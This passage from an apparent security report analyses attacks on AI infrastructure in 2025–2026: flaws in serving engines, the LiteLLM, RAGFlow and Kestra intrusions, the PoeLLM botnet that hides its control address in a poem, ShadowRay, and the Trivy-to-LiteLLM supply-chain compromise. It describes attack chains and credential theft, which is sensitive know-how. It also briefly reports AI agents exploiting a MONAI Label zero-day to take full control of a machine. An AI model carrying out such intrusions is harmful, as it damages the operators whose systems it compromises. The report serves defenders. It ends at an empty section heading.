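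| LMDeploy, picture link (CVE-2026-33626) | Before 0.12.3 | 7.5 | Redirects to internal addresses, up to 0.14.0 |

### Files from strangers

Incomplete fixes are common in this software, partly because an engine now needs code to interpret many kinds of input, including pictures, audio, video, tensors and model files. A feature also often exists in several versions for different models. For example, vLLM's developers had tightened the checks on links after three SSRF advisories, but the code for the MiMo family of models downloaded pictures and audio without those checks. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists this flaw among 37 entries for 2026, compared with 18 for all of 2025. At least one flaw appears twice, so the true increase is a little smaller.

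Most of the 2026 entries describe ways to crash or overload a server. In one test, adding 74 bytes to a request raised the server's peak memory use from about 2 GB to over 13 GB. Such an attack gives the attacker no information. It is a nuisance for the operator of a small server, but a serious problem for a company whose customers all depend on the server.

Malicious model files can exploit flaws in other engines too. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a paper on consumer model-serving software, cites a flaw in llama.cpp, a popular engine for ordinary computers, in which oversized numbers get past an earlier fix to its GGUF reader. It also cites another in the engine SGLang that lets a malicious GGUF file run code. Operators who download models only from trusted publishers are at less risk from such files. Ollama's flaw was worse in this respect because the attacker could upload the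 file.

Small leaks can also help an attacker exploit larger flaws, as they did in vLLM's video processing. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, which runs many kinds of AI model, had a similar problem in 2025. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an outsider could take control of the server by chaining flaws in the part that runs models written in Python, starting with a minor information leak. The main flaw, CVE-2025-23319, lets a specially made request write outside a buffer. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23319* gives it a severity score of 8.1, which takes into account that the attack is complicated.

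Wiz reported the chain to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 25.07. BeyondMachines, a security news site, lists 17 Triton flaws that NVIDIA fixed in three successive versions that year, including those in Wiz's chain. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* quotes the Wiz researchers' warning that an attacker could steal models, alter their answers and move deeper into the network. It is reasonable to expect this of anyone who controls a serving engine, but the researchers were describing possible consequences and reported no victim.

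### Copied code and internal messages

In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (November 2025) of the security company Oligo traced serious flaws in products from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft, vLLM, SGLang and Modular to a single pattern. All the products used ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs, and unpacked the messages with Python's unsafe pickle format. As a result, anyone who could send a message to the right port could take over the machine that received it.

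The Hacker News reports that the pattern began in Meta's software for its Llama models, where it is tracked as CVE-2024-50050 and has severity scores of 6.3 and 9.3. Other projects then reused the code. Sharma, a technology journalist, quotes Lumelsky as saying that developers had copied files "sometimes line-for-line". Such copying is stronger evidence of a common origin than similar flaws alone, since programmers working separately could easily have made the same mistake with pickle.

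The copies made the flaw harder to fix, because Meta's correction did not fix the other projects. According to the news site Cyberwarzone, NVIDIA fixed its TensorRT-LLM engine in version 0.18.2 and Modular corrected its server. vLLM reduced the danger by switching its default to a newer engine that does not contain the vulnerable code. Some other components still had no fix when Lumelsky published.

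How useful such a flaw is to an attacker depends on who can reach the port. In vLLM's case (CVE-2025-30165), the other machines in a cluster connect to a primary machine and accept its messages. An intruder would have to take over the primary machine, or redirect its network traffic, before using the flaw against the rest (OSV, 2026). The realistic danger from this version of ShadowMQ is therefore lateral movement inside a cluster, which an internet scan would not measure.

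Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem on a larger scale in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*. They examined 688 software projects on GitHub and 251 published flaws, and found that AI infrastructure projects often overlap in what they do and repeat the same vulnerable patterns. This can happen even when developers don't copy code, because two teams that each write a function to load a model can both forget the same check.

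### What systematic studies found

Advisories are an uneven sample of flaws because researchers concentrate on popular projects and on mistakes they already know how to find. Three academic studies used more systematic samples, and their findings differ somewhat on whether AI software fails in ways that other software does not.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) covers 295 GitHub advisories for packages related to language models, including many that aren't serving engines. The most common weakness was code injection, in which a program runs text from a user as code, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialisation followed with 22 each. The study found no weakness specific to language models.

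*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that tests vLLM and SGLang by fuzzing, which means sending a program many varied inputs and watching for failures. GRIEF sent each engine many valid requests at the same time and found 15 potential flaws. The developers confirmed 10, and two received CVE numbers. The most serious flaws affected the KV cache, where an engine stores intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. When the engine mixes up these results, one user's request can interfere with another's.

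Ordinary tests that send one request at a time would miss this kind of failure. GitLab's list includes a related vLLM flaw that can put part or all of one user's answer in the response to another user whose request the GPU processed in the same batch. The cause is a number too large for the space reserved for it, one of the oldest mistakes in programming. The two studies are therefore compatible, since the mistakes are mostly conventional but have new consequences because engines process many people's requests together.

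Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, collected 929 bugs from the public records of five engines and sorted them into six kinds of symptom and 28 root causes. They say the engines are prone to bugs because the models demand enormous resources and the engines have to support a variety of hardware. The collection includes bugs of every kind, so 929 is not a count of security flaws.

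### The LMDeploy attack

There is much less evidence that attackers use these flaws. The clearest case involves LMDeploy. The security company Sysdig set up a vulnerable LMDeploy server as a decoy shortly after the advisory appeared, and Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory's publication.

The visitor sent ten requests in eight minutes, first using the picture link to request the machine's cloud credentials. The visitor next looked for a Redis database and tested whether the server could contact an outside address, then read the list of the server's functions and tried one that breaks the connection between machines in a cluster. Finally, the visitor tried several internal ports in 36 seconds, which suggests a script. Someone only checking whether the flaw worked could have stopped much earlier.

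The figure of 12 and a half hours is measured from 21 April 2026, when GitHub's main database published the advisory. The LMDeploy project had posted it on its own page on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig leaves out the earlier date because project pages are hard to search, though an attacker who watches particular projects would have seen the advisory there. The attack was also only the first on Sysdig's own decoy, so someone may have attacked a real server sooner.

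Sysdig notes that no attack code was available in the usual places and argues that such a detailed advisory is practically a prompt for a language model to write some. That is probably true in general, and Sysdig has seen the same sequence with other little-known products. But this attacker hardly needed AI, because the advisory contained a complete example request, and the attacker's first request named the same model and internal address as the example. Sysdig presents no evidence that the attacker used AI.

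### How many flaws attackers use

The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that databases had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year by mid-November. According to figures it cites from the security firm VulnCheck, attackers are known to exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. An operator who knows nothing else about a new flaw can therefore reasonably expect that nobody will exploit it.

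The LMDeploy attack doesn't contradict this. At a rate of 1.4%, more than a thousand of the year's flaws would have known attacks, and some of those attacks would come within hours. The speed of this attack also gave Sysdig a reason to publish it. Security companies rarely write about decoys that nobody attacked, so published cases can't show how long attackers usually take.

The 1.4% figure covers all software, including programs that few people can reach over a network. LMDeploy accepted connections from any network without requiring a key, and the advisory explained what an attacker would need to send. Flaws with these properties should attract attackers more often than average, although none of the published studies gives a rate for serving engines alone.

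The rate also counts only attacks that somebody has seen and recorded. LMDeploy was missing from the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, when Sysdig wrote about the attack, but Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting lmdeploy package* (2026) marks the flaw as "Attacked". Whether a flaw counts as exploited could therefore depend on the list used. For little-known engines, it may also depend on whether any company happens to run a suitable decoy.

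Severity scores are a poor substitute for this information. Of the four flaws in the table, LMDeploy's has the lowest score and the best evidence of an attack. CISA also assesses new flaws. For vLLM's video flaw, it recorded no known exploitation but judged that criminals could automate the attack (MITRE, *CVE-2026-22778*, 2026). For the main Triton flaw, it recorded no known exploitation and judged the attack hard to automate (GCVE, 2025). CISA made both assessments within about a day of publication, so they are weak evidence about what happened later.

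Unlike CVSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It gave LMDeploy's users no warning. Five days after the attack, Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-33626* still showed a probability of 0.0 and a rank in the 12th percentile of all flaws. Snyk's later figures are 8.7% and the 93rd percentile, so EPSS seems to have reacted to attacks on this flaw instead of predicting them. Bitsight's *CVE-2026-7482 Details* puts the Ollama flaw in only the 58th percentile, despite its CVSS score of 9.1.

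VulnCheck attributes most of the increase in recorded flaws to AI. Clubic reports that the share of flaws that are exploited has stayed about the same, which would mean the number exploited has roughly doubled along with the total, from under 700 in 2025 to about 1,400. If AI-assisted searching were finding many mistakes that would never have interested an attacker, that share should have fallen.

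Automated searching also makes each advisory more useful to people looking for the next flaw. Dong and colleagues built INFRASCOPE, a tool that searches other projects for variants of known flaws. It found more than 20 variants across 20 AI infrastructure projects. By the time the paper appeared in May 2026, developers had acknowledged 11 of these and only four had received CVE numbers, so most were not yet in the totals used to calculate exploitation rates.

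## Recorded attacks on AI gateways and orchestration systems

Security companies that monitor their customers' servers can see what an intruder does after getting into a real system, which advisories and decoys rarely show. The most detailed account of this for AI infrastructure is *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), published in August 2026, which describes three break-ins that Microsoft investigated. The targets were a LiteLLM gateway, the workflow engine Kestra, and RAGFlow, software that finds company documents for a model to use.

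### The LiteLLM break-in

LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some of these tools run on the gateway's own machine, so the user who adds one must specify the command that starts it. A test function lets the user try the connection before adding the tool. In versions vulnerable to CVE-2026-42271, this function ran whatever command the request contained.

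The test function required a login, but LiteLLM uses a web framework, Starlette, that had a flaw (CVE-2026-48710) in how it checked which website a request was meant for. In some configurations, an attacker could use this flaw to bypass LiteLLM's login. The security company Horizon3.ai confirmed that the two flaws together let an attacker without a login run commands on the gateway, according to CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit*, which tells operators to update both packages.

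Gund and Maniath are highly confident that the intruder came in through the exposed gateway, because the gateway's own process started the malicious commands. They say only that the entry was consistent with this pair of flaws.

The intruder first searched the gateway's environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts) for model providers' keys, LiteLLM's master key, the database password and the password for the administration page. The malicious code had three ways to send out what it found, in case the machine lacked the tool for one of them or a firewall blocked it.

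More malware followed, disguised as an ordinary system service. It checked its permissions on the machine and looked for cryptominers that other intruders had installed. It then adjusted the processor settings for mining and deleted the scheduled tasks that restarted the rival miners.

The intruder also used the database password to log in to the gateway's database on Microsoft's Azure cloud and copied the records of models and virtual keys. The login came from the gateway's own machine and used its account, so a database administrator would have had trouble telling it from normal use.

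To keep access, the intruder added a login key to a service account, set the malware to restart itself, and marked its files so that they were hard to delete. Installing the LiteLLM update alone closes the original entrance but leaves the intruder's login in place. The stolen keys also keep working until somebody cancels them. Gund and Maniath list the exposure of these keys among the effects of the attack but describe no case of anyone using them.

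### Why a gateway is worth more than a model server

Provider keys stolen from a gateway work from anywhere and give access to the strongest commercial models, whereas a stranger who finds an open Ollama server can usually use only that machine and its models. The gateway's virtual keys also let an intruder pose as one of the company's own applications.

A compromised gateway may also give attackers access to the rest of a company's cloud account. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) describes how Wiz used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code for places where a user's input could be run as code. LiteLLM lets administrators write "guardrails", filters for prompts and answers, in Python. Wiz found that anyone with administrator access could use this feature to run code with full control of the machine (CVE-2026-59821). In its tests, Wiz obtained the gateway's cloud credentials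 this way.

Wiz scanned 3,074 gateways on the internet and found that 294, nearly one in ten, gave administrator access to anyone who used a default master key or required no login, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). Wiz also found a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, that let a caller open an MCP session with an invented token, and confirmed it on hundreds of gateways. These are counts of gateways that an attacker could have entered, and Wiz doesn't present them as break-ins.

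In at least one case, attackers used a gateway key to do much more than run up a bill for model use. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attackers who published the poisoned LiteLLM release in October 2026 had first stolen GitHub tokens using a leaked master key that nobody had cancelled.

Companies would not necessarily be safer without gateways, because each application would then need its own copy of a provider key, and an attacker could steal it from any of them. A gateway reduces the number of places to protect but makes a failure at the gateway much worse. Brandefense, a security company, therefore recommends protecting gateways as strongly as the systems that manage a company's logins.

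LiteLLM is present in over a third of the cloud environments that Wiz monitors. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* counts four security events involving it in the first half of 2026. One was an SQL injection flaw that attackers exploited on real systems. Such a flaw lets a caller insert commands into a program's database queries.

### Hidden theft at RAGFlow, mining at Kestra

The first sign of the RAGFlow intrusion was a request from the server to an address an outsider had supplied, which looked like a test for server-side request forgery (SSRF). Several days later the intruder ran code on the server but did not install a cryptocurrency miner. The intruder used this access to alter the part of RAGFlow that saves the settings for each model provider.

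From then on, whenever someone entered a provider's key, RAGFlow sent the intruder a copy. The added code suppressed its own error messages, so RAGFlow kept working even if the copying failed, and the code reloaded whenever RAGFlow restarted. If an operator noticed that a key was being misused and entered a new one, the intruder would have received the new key too.

Gund and Maniath name several flaws the attacker could have used to run code, but have low confidence about which one it was. Microsoft's monitoring software records new programs as they start, and RAGFlow would have run the attacker's code inside its existing process, so the software's records couldn't show which part of RAGFlow had let the attacker in. Microsoft reconstructed the theft mainly from the commands that followed and the changed files.

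The Kestra attack was easier to trace. Kestra had a login flaw, CVE-2026-49869, that let a stranger create and run a workflow. Gund and Maniath say with high confidence that the intruder probably used this flaw, although their summary table lists it only as relevant context. The intruder's workflow opened a command line, searched other containers for passwords and installed a miner. A later workflow collected more data and saved it in Kestra's own storage, which left fewer suspicious files.

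### PoeLLM, a botnet directed by a poem

A botnet is a group of hijacked machines under one operator's control. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the telecom company Lumen, found a botnet of AI servers while investigating a compromised Ivanti Sentry device, which manages mobile access to company networks. In June 2026, the device contacted an unfamiliar server and then began scanning for other vulnerable devices. The researchers traced the server to malware they called PoeLLM, which had infected more than 3,400 servers since April (Kapko, 2026, *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet*).

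The PoeLLM malware finds its control server, which sends commands to infected machines, by reading a poem on GitHub called "On the Nature of Connection". It picks out four words from fixed places in the text and uses a built-in dictionary to turn each word into a number, such as 92 for "driver" and 119 for "diode". The four numbers form the IP address of the current control server. If the malware itself contained the address, defenders who found a copy could read the address and block it.

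The operator can therefore move the whole botnet to a new server by changing four words. The operator had done this 11 times by October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. The poem contains no link, download or encrypted text, so a reader without the malware would have no reason to be suspicious. Many of the control servers never appeared in the shared databases where security researchers report malicious addresses.

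Markovic (2026) reports in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* that the poem first appeared on 13 April. In May, the operator began scanning the internet, mostly for the usual ports of LiteLLM and Gotenberg, a program that converts documents to PDF. When a scan found a vulnerable server, another machine sent it a request that made it download the malware. The infected server then mined cryptocurrency and helped look for new victims.

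The sample of PoeLLM that Black Lotus Labs examined attacked the same LiteLLM test function as the intruder in Microsoft's case. LiteLLM's developers had fixed the flaw in April. CISA confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting it, and CybelAngel puts the gap between disclosure and exploitation at 50 days. The gap may have been shorter, since PoeLLM's operator was already scanning for LiteLLM in May. Organisations that waited for CISA's warning before updating LiteLLM could already have been attacked.

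The figure of 3,400 covers the whole period since April, so fewer servers may have been infected at any one time. Not all of them ran AI software. Black Lotus Labs thinks most victims had vulnerable versions of tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama, but hundreds ran Gotenberg or Gitea, a program for storing source code. The operator seems to have chosen software that was easy to break into, whether or not it was related to AI.

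The evidence so far points to a fairly ordinary mining business. The operator probably speaks Italian, since the code contained comments in Italian and the operator tested it on servers in Italy. PoeLLM also lets the operator run commands on victims' machines, and so perhaps use their models or steal their keys. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that the operator had created "a private army of AI-enabled proxies", but also said that the team was still investigating what the operator had done beyond scanning and mining.

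In November, Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) described another Linux malware program that finds its control server through a poem. Older versions read files on GitHub, and newer ones read Pastebin, a text-sharing site. The malware protects a second program that removes rival miners and adds the operator's login key, much like the malware in Microsoft's LiteLLM case. The same group could be behind both, or someone using similar code. The press had also explained the poem trick in detail by then, so an imitator could have copied it. Claude, working as an agent, analysed a malware sample that a researcher had supplied and wrote up the findings.

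Since mid-November, versions of this malware have also attacked Ollama by posing as a library of models. When an Ollama server downloads a fake model, the model's file names make Ollama save the files outside the model folder, which plants a miner on the machine. This kind of attack would leave traces like the models from bare IP addresses that Rapid7 found, but Rapid7's scan took place slightly before these versions appeared.

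### Cloud credentials through MLflow

Teams use MLflow to track their experiments and store versions of their models. It can also send a webhook, an automatic message to another program, for example when someone registers a new model. As with LiteLLM, the flaw was in a test function. The function sent a trial message to an address the user supplied and returned the reply. By default it didn't require a login, so a stranger could use MLflow to contact addresses inside the company's network.

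MLflow's developers had added a protection against this in version 3.10.0, but it checked only the original address. MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) explains that MLflow then followed redirects without checking them. MLflow also looked up the website's name again before connecting, so an attacker could change where the name led after the check. Version 3.15.0 corrects both problems. LMDeploy's developers had made the same redirect mistake when they fixed their picture links.

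Attackers exploited the MLflow flaw to steal credentials from the cloud metadata service, Arghire (2026) reported on 20 August in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. SecurityWeek cites the security company watchTowr as its source for this and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3.

If the MLflow server can read every storage area in the cloud account, an attacker who steals its credentials can too, including any training data or models stored there. The attacker can do this from another computer, so monitoring software on the MLflow server wouldn't record it.

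### Workflow builders and the US catalogue

CISA adds a flaw to its public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities only when it has reliable evidence that someone has used the flaw in an attack. An entry doesn't show how many victims there were or what they lost. Flaws missing from the catalogue may also have been exploited, as the attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy showed.

The catalogue helps in judging warnings about workflow builders such as Langflow, Flowise and n8n. These tools let users assemble an AI application on screen by connecting steps, some of which run code. An attacker who gets past the login can often add their own step, so flaws in the login or in how the tool handles code are especially serious.

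The evidence is strongest for Langflow. In May 2025, CISA listed CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in which a function for checking users' code ran parts of that code without requiring a login. Attackers were exploiting a critical Langflow flaw again in September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026). Wiz also investigated a break-in through Langflow at one of the cloud environments it monitors. The intruder hid a miner in a folder called ".claude", the name Anthropic's coding tool uses for its settings folder.

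An n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, was added to the catalogue in March 2026. An attacker needs an account to exploit the flaw, so it is most dangerous where many people can log in or someone has stolen a password. VulnCheck reported attacks in April 2026 on CVE-2025-59528, a Flowise flaw that lets an attacker run code through the settings for an MCP connection. LiteLLM's flaw was in the same kind of feature.

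*NadMesh Botnet* (SA_Admin_Staff, 2026), a post on a security company's forum, describes a botnet that scans for n8n, Ollama and other AI tools. The botnet's operator claims to have stolen 3,811 Amazon cloud keys, but criminals have reasons to exaggerate such numbers. Scanning for n8n also isn't evidence that the botnet has broken into it.

CISA has also listed flaws in less familiar AI software. Brandefense mentions CVE-2026-102895 in GPUStack, which manages groups of GPU servers. GPUStack trusted requests that seemed to come from its own machine, so an attacker could bypass the login. In November 2026 CISA added a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. AI agents had used it to gain full control of a machine before a fix existed, according to *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, 2026).

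### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

The longest-running dispute over whether an open system counts as flawed is about Ray's job service, which doesn't require a login. Anyscale, Ray's maker, said this was intended. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been using the job service since September 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. They had got into hundreds of Ray clusters, and many installed cryptocurrency miners, but some clusters also contained models, database passwords and keys for AI services. Because Anyscale disputed the flaw, there was no corrected version to install, and some security scanners didn't warn about it.

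Following Anyscale's advice to keep Ray on a trusted network would have prevented these attacks, but many operators hadn't done so. The dispute made a serious danger look like a matter of opinion to those operators.

Oligo described a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in November 2025. This time, attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to spread from one machine to the rest of a cluster, and used hijacked clusters to attack others. They also limited their miners to about 60% of the processor so that victims were less likely to notice.

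After the 2024 report, Anyscale released a tool that lets operators check whether their Ray ports are open to the internet. Newer versions of Ray also have an optional token login, which lets operators refuse unknown callers within Ray itself. But a cluster remains as open as before unless its operator updates Ray and turns the login on.

### Whether attacks are increasing

Wiz, which monitors thousands of cloud environments, reports that activity targeting AI infrastructure roughly doubled from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. For comparison, the total number of significant incidents it reported to customers rose by 60% in the same period. Its research and incident-response teams compiled the figures.

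It is unclear exactly what doubled, because Wiz gives no number of attacks on AI systems for either half-year and supports the claim with software flaws and leaked credentials as well as attacks. It separately reports that the number of new flaws it highlighted to customers, across all kinds of software, also roughly doubled. Part of the increase in AI activity could therefore be flaws that researchers found and nobody exploited. Wiz acknowledges that some of these discoveries are due to the security industry's growing interest in AI, including its own, and describes the compromise of AI tools as still relatively rare.

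There were also more AI systems to attack. Censys's count of exposed addresses grew by over 60% in nine months. The two companies measured different things over different periods, but if the number of targets grew at anything like that rate, the risk to an individual server rose by much less than the doubling suggests.

Each company's view also depends on where it has sensors. Microsoft and Wiz mainly see their own customers, who have paid for some protection and are unlikely to include the owner of a forgotten Ollama server at home. Black Lotus Labs studies network traffic, so it can see victims who have never bought a security product, but traffic records don't show what an intruder read on a machine.

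Mining is probably overrepresented in all these records because it is easier to detect than key theft. A miner uses a lot of processor time and keeps contacting known mining services. Contact with one such service, Kryptex, was the main thing that PoeLLM's first 900 known victims had in common. A thief who copies a gateway's keys may need only a few seconds and one outgoing message. If the thief then uses a virtual key through the gateway, the request looks like one from the application the key was issued to, and the theft may go unnoticed until someone checks the bill.

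## Reconstructions of software supply-chain compromises

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through software, models or data they trust. An attacker who tampers with gateway software before companies install it can steal keys from many companies at once, whereas breaking into an installed gateway can expose one company's keys. LiteLLM suffered two supply-chain compromises in 2026, in March and October, and its developers published an account of each. They could use their own logs to date steps whose timing outsiders would have had to guess.

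### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The March compromise began with Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known flaws. Its owner, Aqua Security, keeps the code on GitHub, where automated workflows run whenever someone proposes a change. One of Trivy's workflows unsafely ran strangers' code with access to the project's secrets, so anyone could propose a change containing code that stole them.

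According to Snyk, the workflow had been in place since October 2025, and a Boost Security tool flagged it on 29 November. On 28 February 2026, an attacker known as hackerbot-claw used the workflow to steal an access token that at least 33 of Aqua's workflows relied on.

The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers used the remaining access on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, and tamper with two add-ons that run Trivy inside other projects' workflows. In one add-on, they redirected 76 of the 77 version tags to malicious code. A tag is a label that anyone with enough access can move, so a project that had used the same version tag for years could run code written that month. The attackers copied the author names, dates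 and messages of the original versions to make the forgeries look old.

The malicious code ran before the real scan, which then gave its usual results. The malicious code searched the build machine for secrets and sent them to a web address that looked like Aqua's, with two letters swapped. The Trivy team contained the attack after about three hours, but three days later the attackers returned, published two tampered container images and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

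LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner in its build process. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three mistakes that let the attackers go further. The build didn't specify which version of Trivy to use, every build step shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. A compromised scanner could therefore read credentials it didn't need.

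Dholakia and Jaff present this as their current understanding, but other evidence supports it. The web infrastructure company Akamai (2026) found that the malicious LiteLLM releases carried the same credential-stealing program as the Trivy attack.

### Two releases on PyPI

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, followed by 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed LiteLLM's build system and did not change the source code on GitHub, so a user who read that code would have found nothing wrong.

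In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the malware could run even if the user never used LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware looked for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a longer list, which includes command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that LiteLLM doesn't own.

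A programming mistake exposed the attack. According to the security company Integrity360, the startup file kept launching new processes until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, whose staff found the malware at 11:48. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters. FutureSearch reported the release to PyPI. Meanwhile, the attackers flooded the public discussion on GitHub with bot comments and used a hijacked maintainer account to close it.

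PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the total exposure as 2 hours and 32 minutes, about half of it before anyone reported the malware. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. That can't be right if measured from the first upload, because FutureSearch found the malware 69 minutes after that upload. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and blocked the packages itself.

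### Downloads and victims

PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. Automated systems probably made many of these downloads, and some of the machines involved would have had little worth stealing.

In August, the security company CloudSEK published a widely quoted estimate of more than 2,500 organisations. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, writes that the attack harvested secrets from these organisations, while Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes that it may have exposed their credentials. The more cautious wording is probably correct, because Corgea (2026) describes the 2,500 organisations, along with some 434,000 automated build pipelines, as a "reconstructed exposure set", meaning the places where the malware could have run.

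Very few victims have come forward. The best known is Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers. At the end of March, Mercor told TechCrunch that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it, along with thousands of other companies. The extortion group Lapsus$ had by then claimed to have Mercor's data. The statement is good evidence that Mercor was affected, but the company had no obvious way of knowing how many others were. Mercor also did not explain in the statement how data stolen through one group's malware had ended up with another group.

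The CVE numbers in reports about these events are easy to mix up. CVE-2026-33634, which has a severity score of 9.4, refers to the Trivy compromise (Minimus, *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack*). The malicious LiteLLM packages are listed in a database of Python advisories as *PYSEC-2026-2* (OSV, 2026). CVE-2026-42208, announced in April in *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), is an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's own code and is unrelated to the stolen credentials. A company that fixed that flaw would still have had to replace any keys stolen in March.

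### How far one bad package reaches

Most programs depend on other software. Suppose a company's chat assistant uses an agent framework that depends on LiteLLM. The company's developers may never have heard of LiteLLM, but their build server installs it. The framework accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, and the build happens to run at noon UTC on 24 March.

| How the company installs packages | LiteLLM version it gets at noon | Malicious? |
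|---|---|---|
| Newest version of everything | 1.82.8 | Yes |
| Fixed version of the framework only | 1.82.8 | Yes |
| Lock file made the week before | The one recorded in the file | No |
| Lock file renewed at noon | 1.82.8 | Yes |
| Three-day waiting period | The newest that is at least three days old | No |

A lock file records the exact version and a checksum of every package, including the ones that other packages bring in. Fixing only the framework's version doesn't help, because installing the framework still pulls in the newest LiteLLM. A lock file protects only until somebody regenerates it. If they do so while the malicious version is available, the file can record that version and its matching checksum.

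By PyPI's figures, LiteLLM averages roughly 1,700 installations a minute. At that rate, there would have been about 258,000 installations while the malicious versions were available. The malicious versions were downloaded 119,000 times, or 46% of that total, and PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations fetched the newest version available. The true share could be somewhat different because the calculation relies on a weekly average, but a large number of users clearly avoided the malware by requesting an older version.

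Waiting three days before installing a new version would have protected users from both LiteLLM compromises, since PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours each time. But waiting works only if someone else finds the problem in the meantime. FutureSearch found this compromise because it had installed the new version straight away. If everyone waited, users would discover fewer compromises by accident, though security companies would still inspect new packages as they appeared.

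Waiting to install new releases delays fixes for flaws that attackers may already be exploiting, so PyPI recommends combining the wait with a tool that looks for known flaws. The update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for security fixes by default.

### TeamPCP and the arrests in Australia

The malware in the Trivy attack contained a comment calling it "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group that had previously broken into badly configured cloud systems, including Ray clusters. Aqua Security accepts that the comment could be a false trail, but considers the attribution plausible because the malware has similarities to the group's earlier tools.

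Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attackers' campaign from Trivy to JavaScript packages, then to KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx, and then to LiteLLM. Three days later the attackers published malicious versions of a package from the communications company Telnyx. Credentials stolen from one victim often let the attackers publish malware through the next. According to Akamai, the ransomware group Vect then announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which gave companies another reason to worry about stolen credentials.

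TeamPCP also encouraged imitators. In May, Krebs reports, the source code of its self-spreading program Shai-Hulud appeared online, and the group offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest supply-chain attack with it. Scores depended on how often people downloaded the packages an entrant had compromised. The same month, a campaign researchers named "Mini Shai-Hulud" put malware into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including version 2.4.6 of the package for using models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral without that package (LiteLLM, 2026). Now that anyone can use Shai-Hulud's code, its presence in an attack is weak evidence of who was responsible.

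On 26 August, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP and received cryptocurrency for their work (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* reports a police estimate that the group's campaign potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over 500,000 credentials. This estimate is lower than CloudSEK's for LiteLLM alone, even though it covers the whole campaign, so the two must measure different things.

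The arrests may not have stopped TeamPCP. Austin Larsen, a Google analyst, told Krebs that the group was "not a structured criminal crew with a single operator" but a community of skilled individuals. Eight weeks after the charges, someone compromised LiteLLM again. Nobody has publicly identified that attacker, and the timing alone is no reason to blame TeamPCP.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

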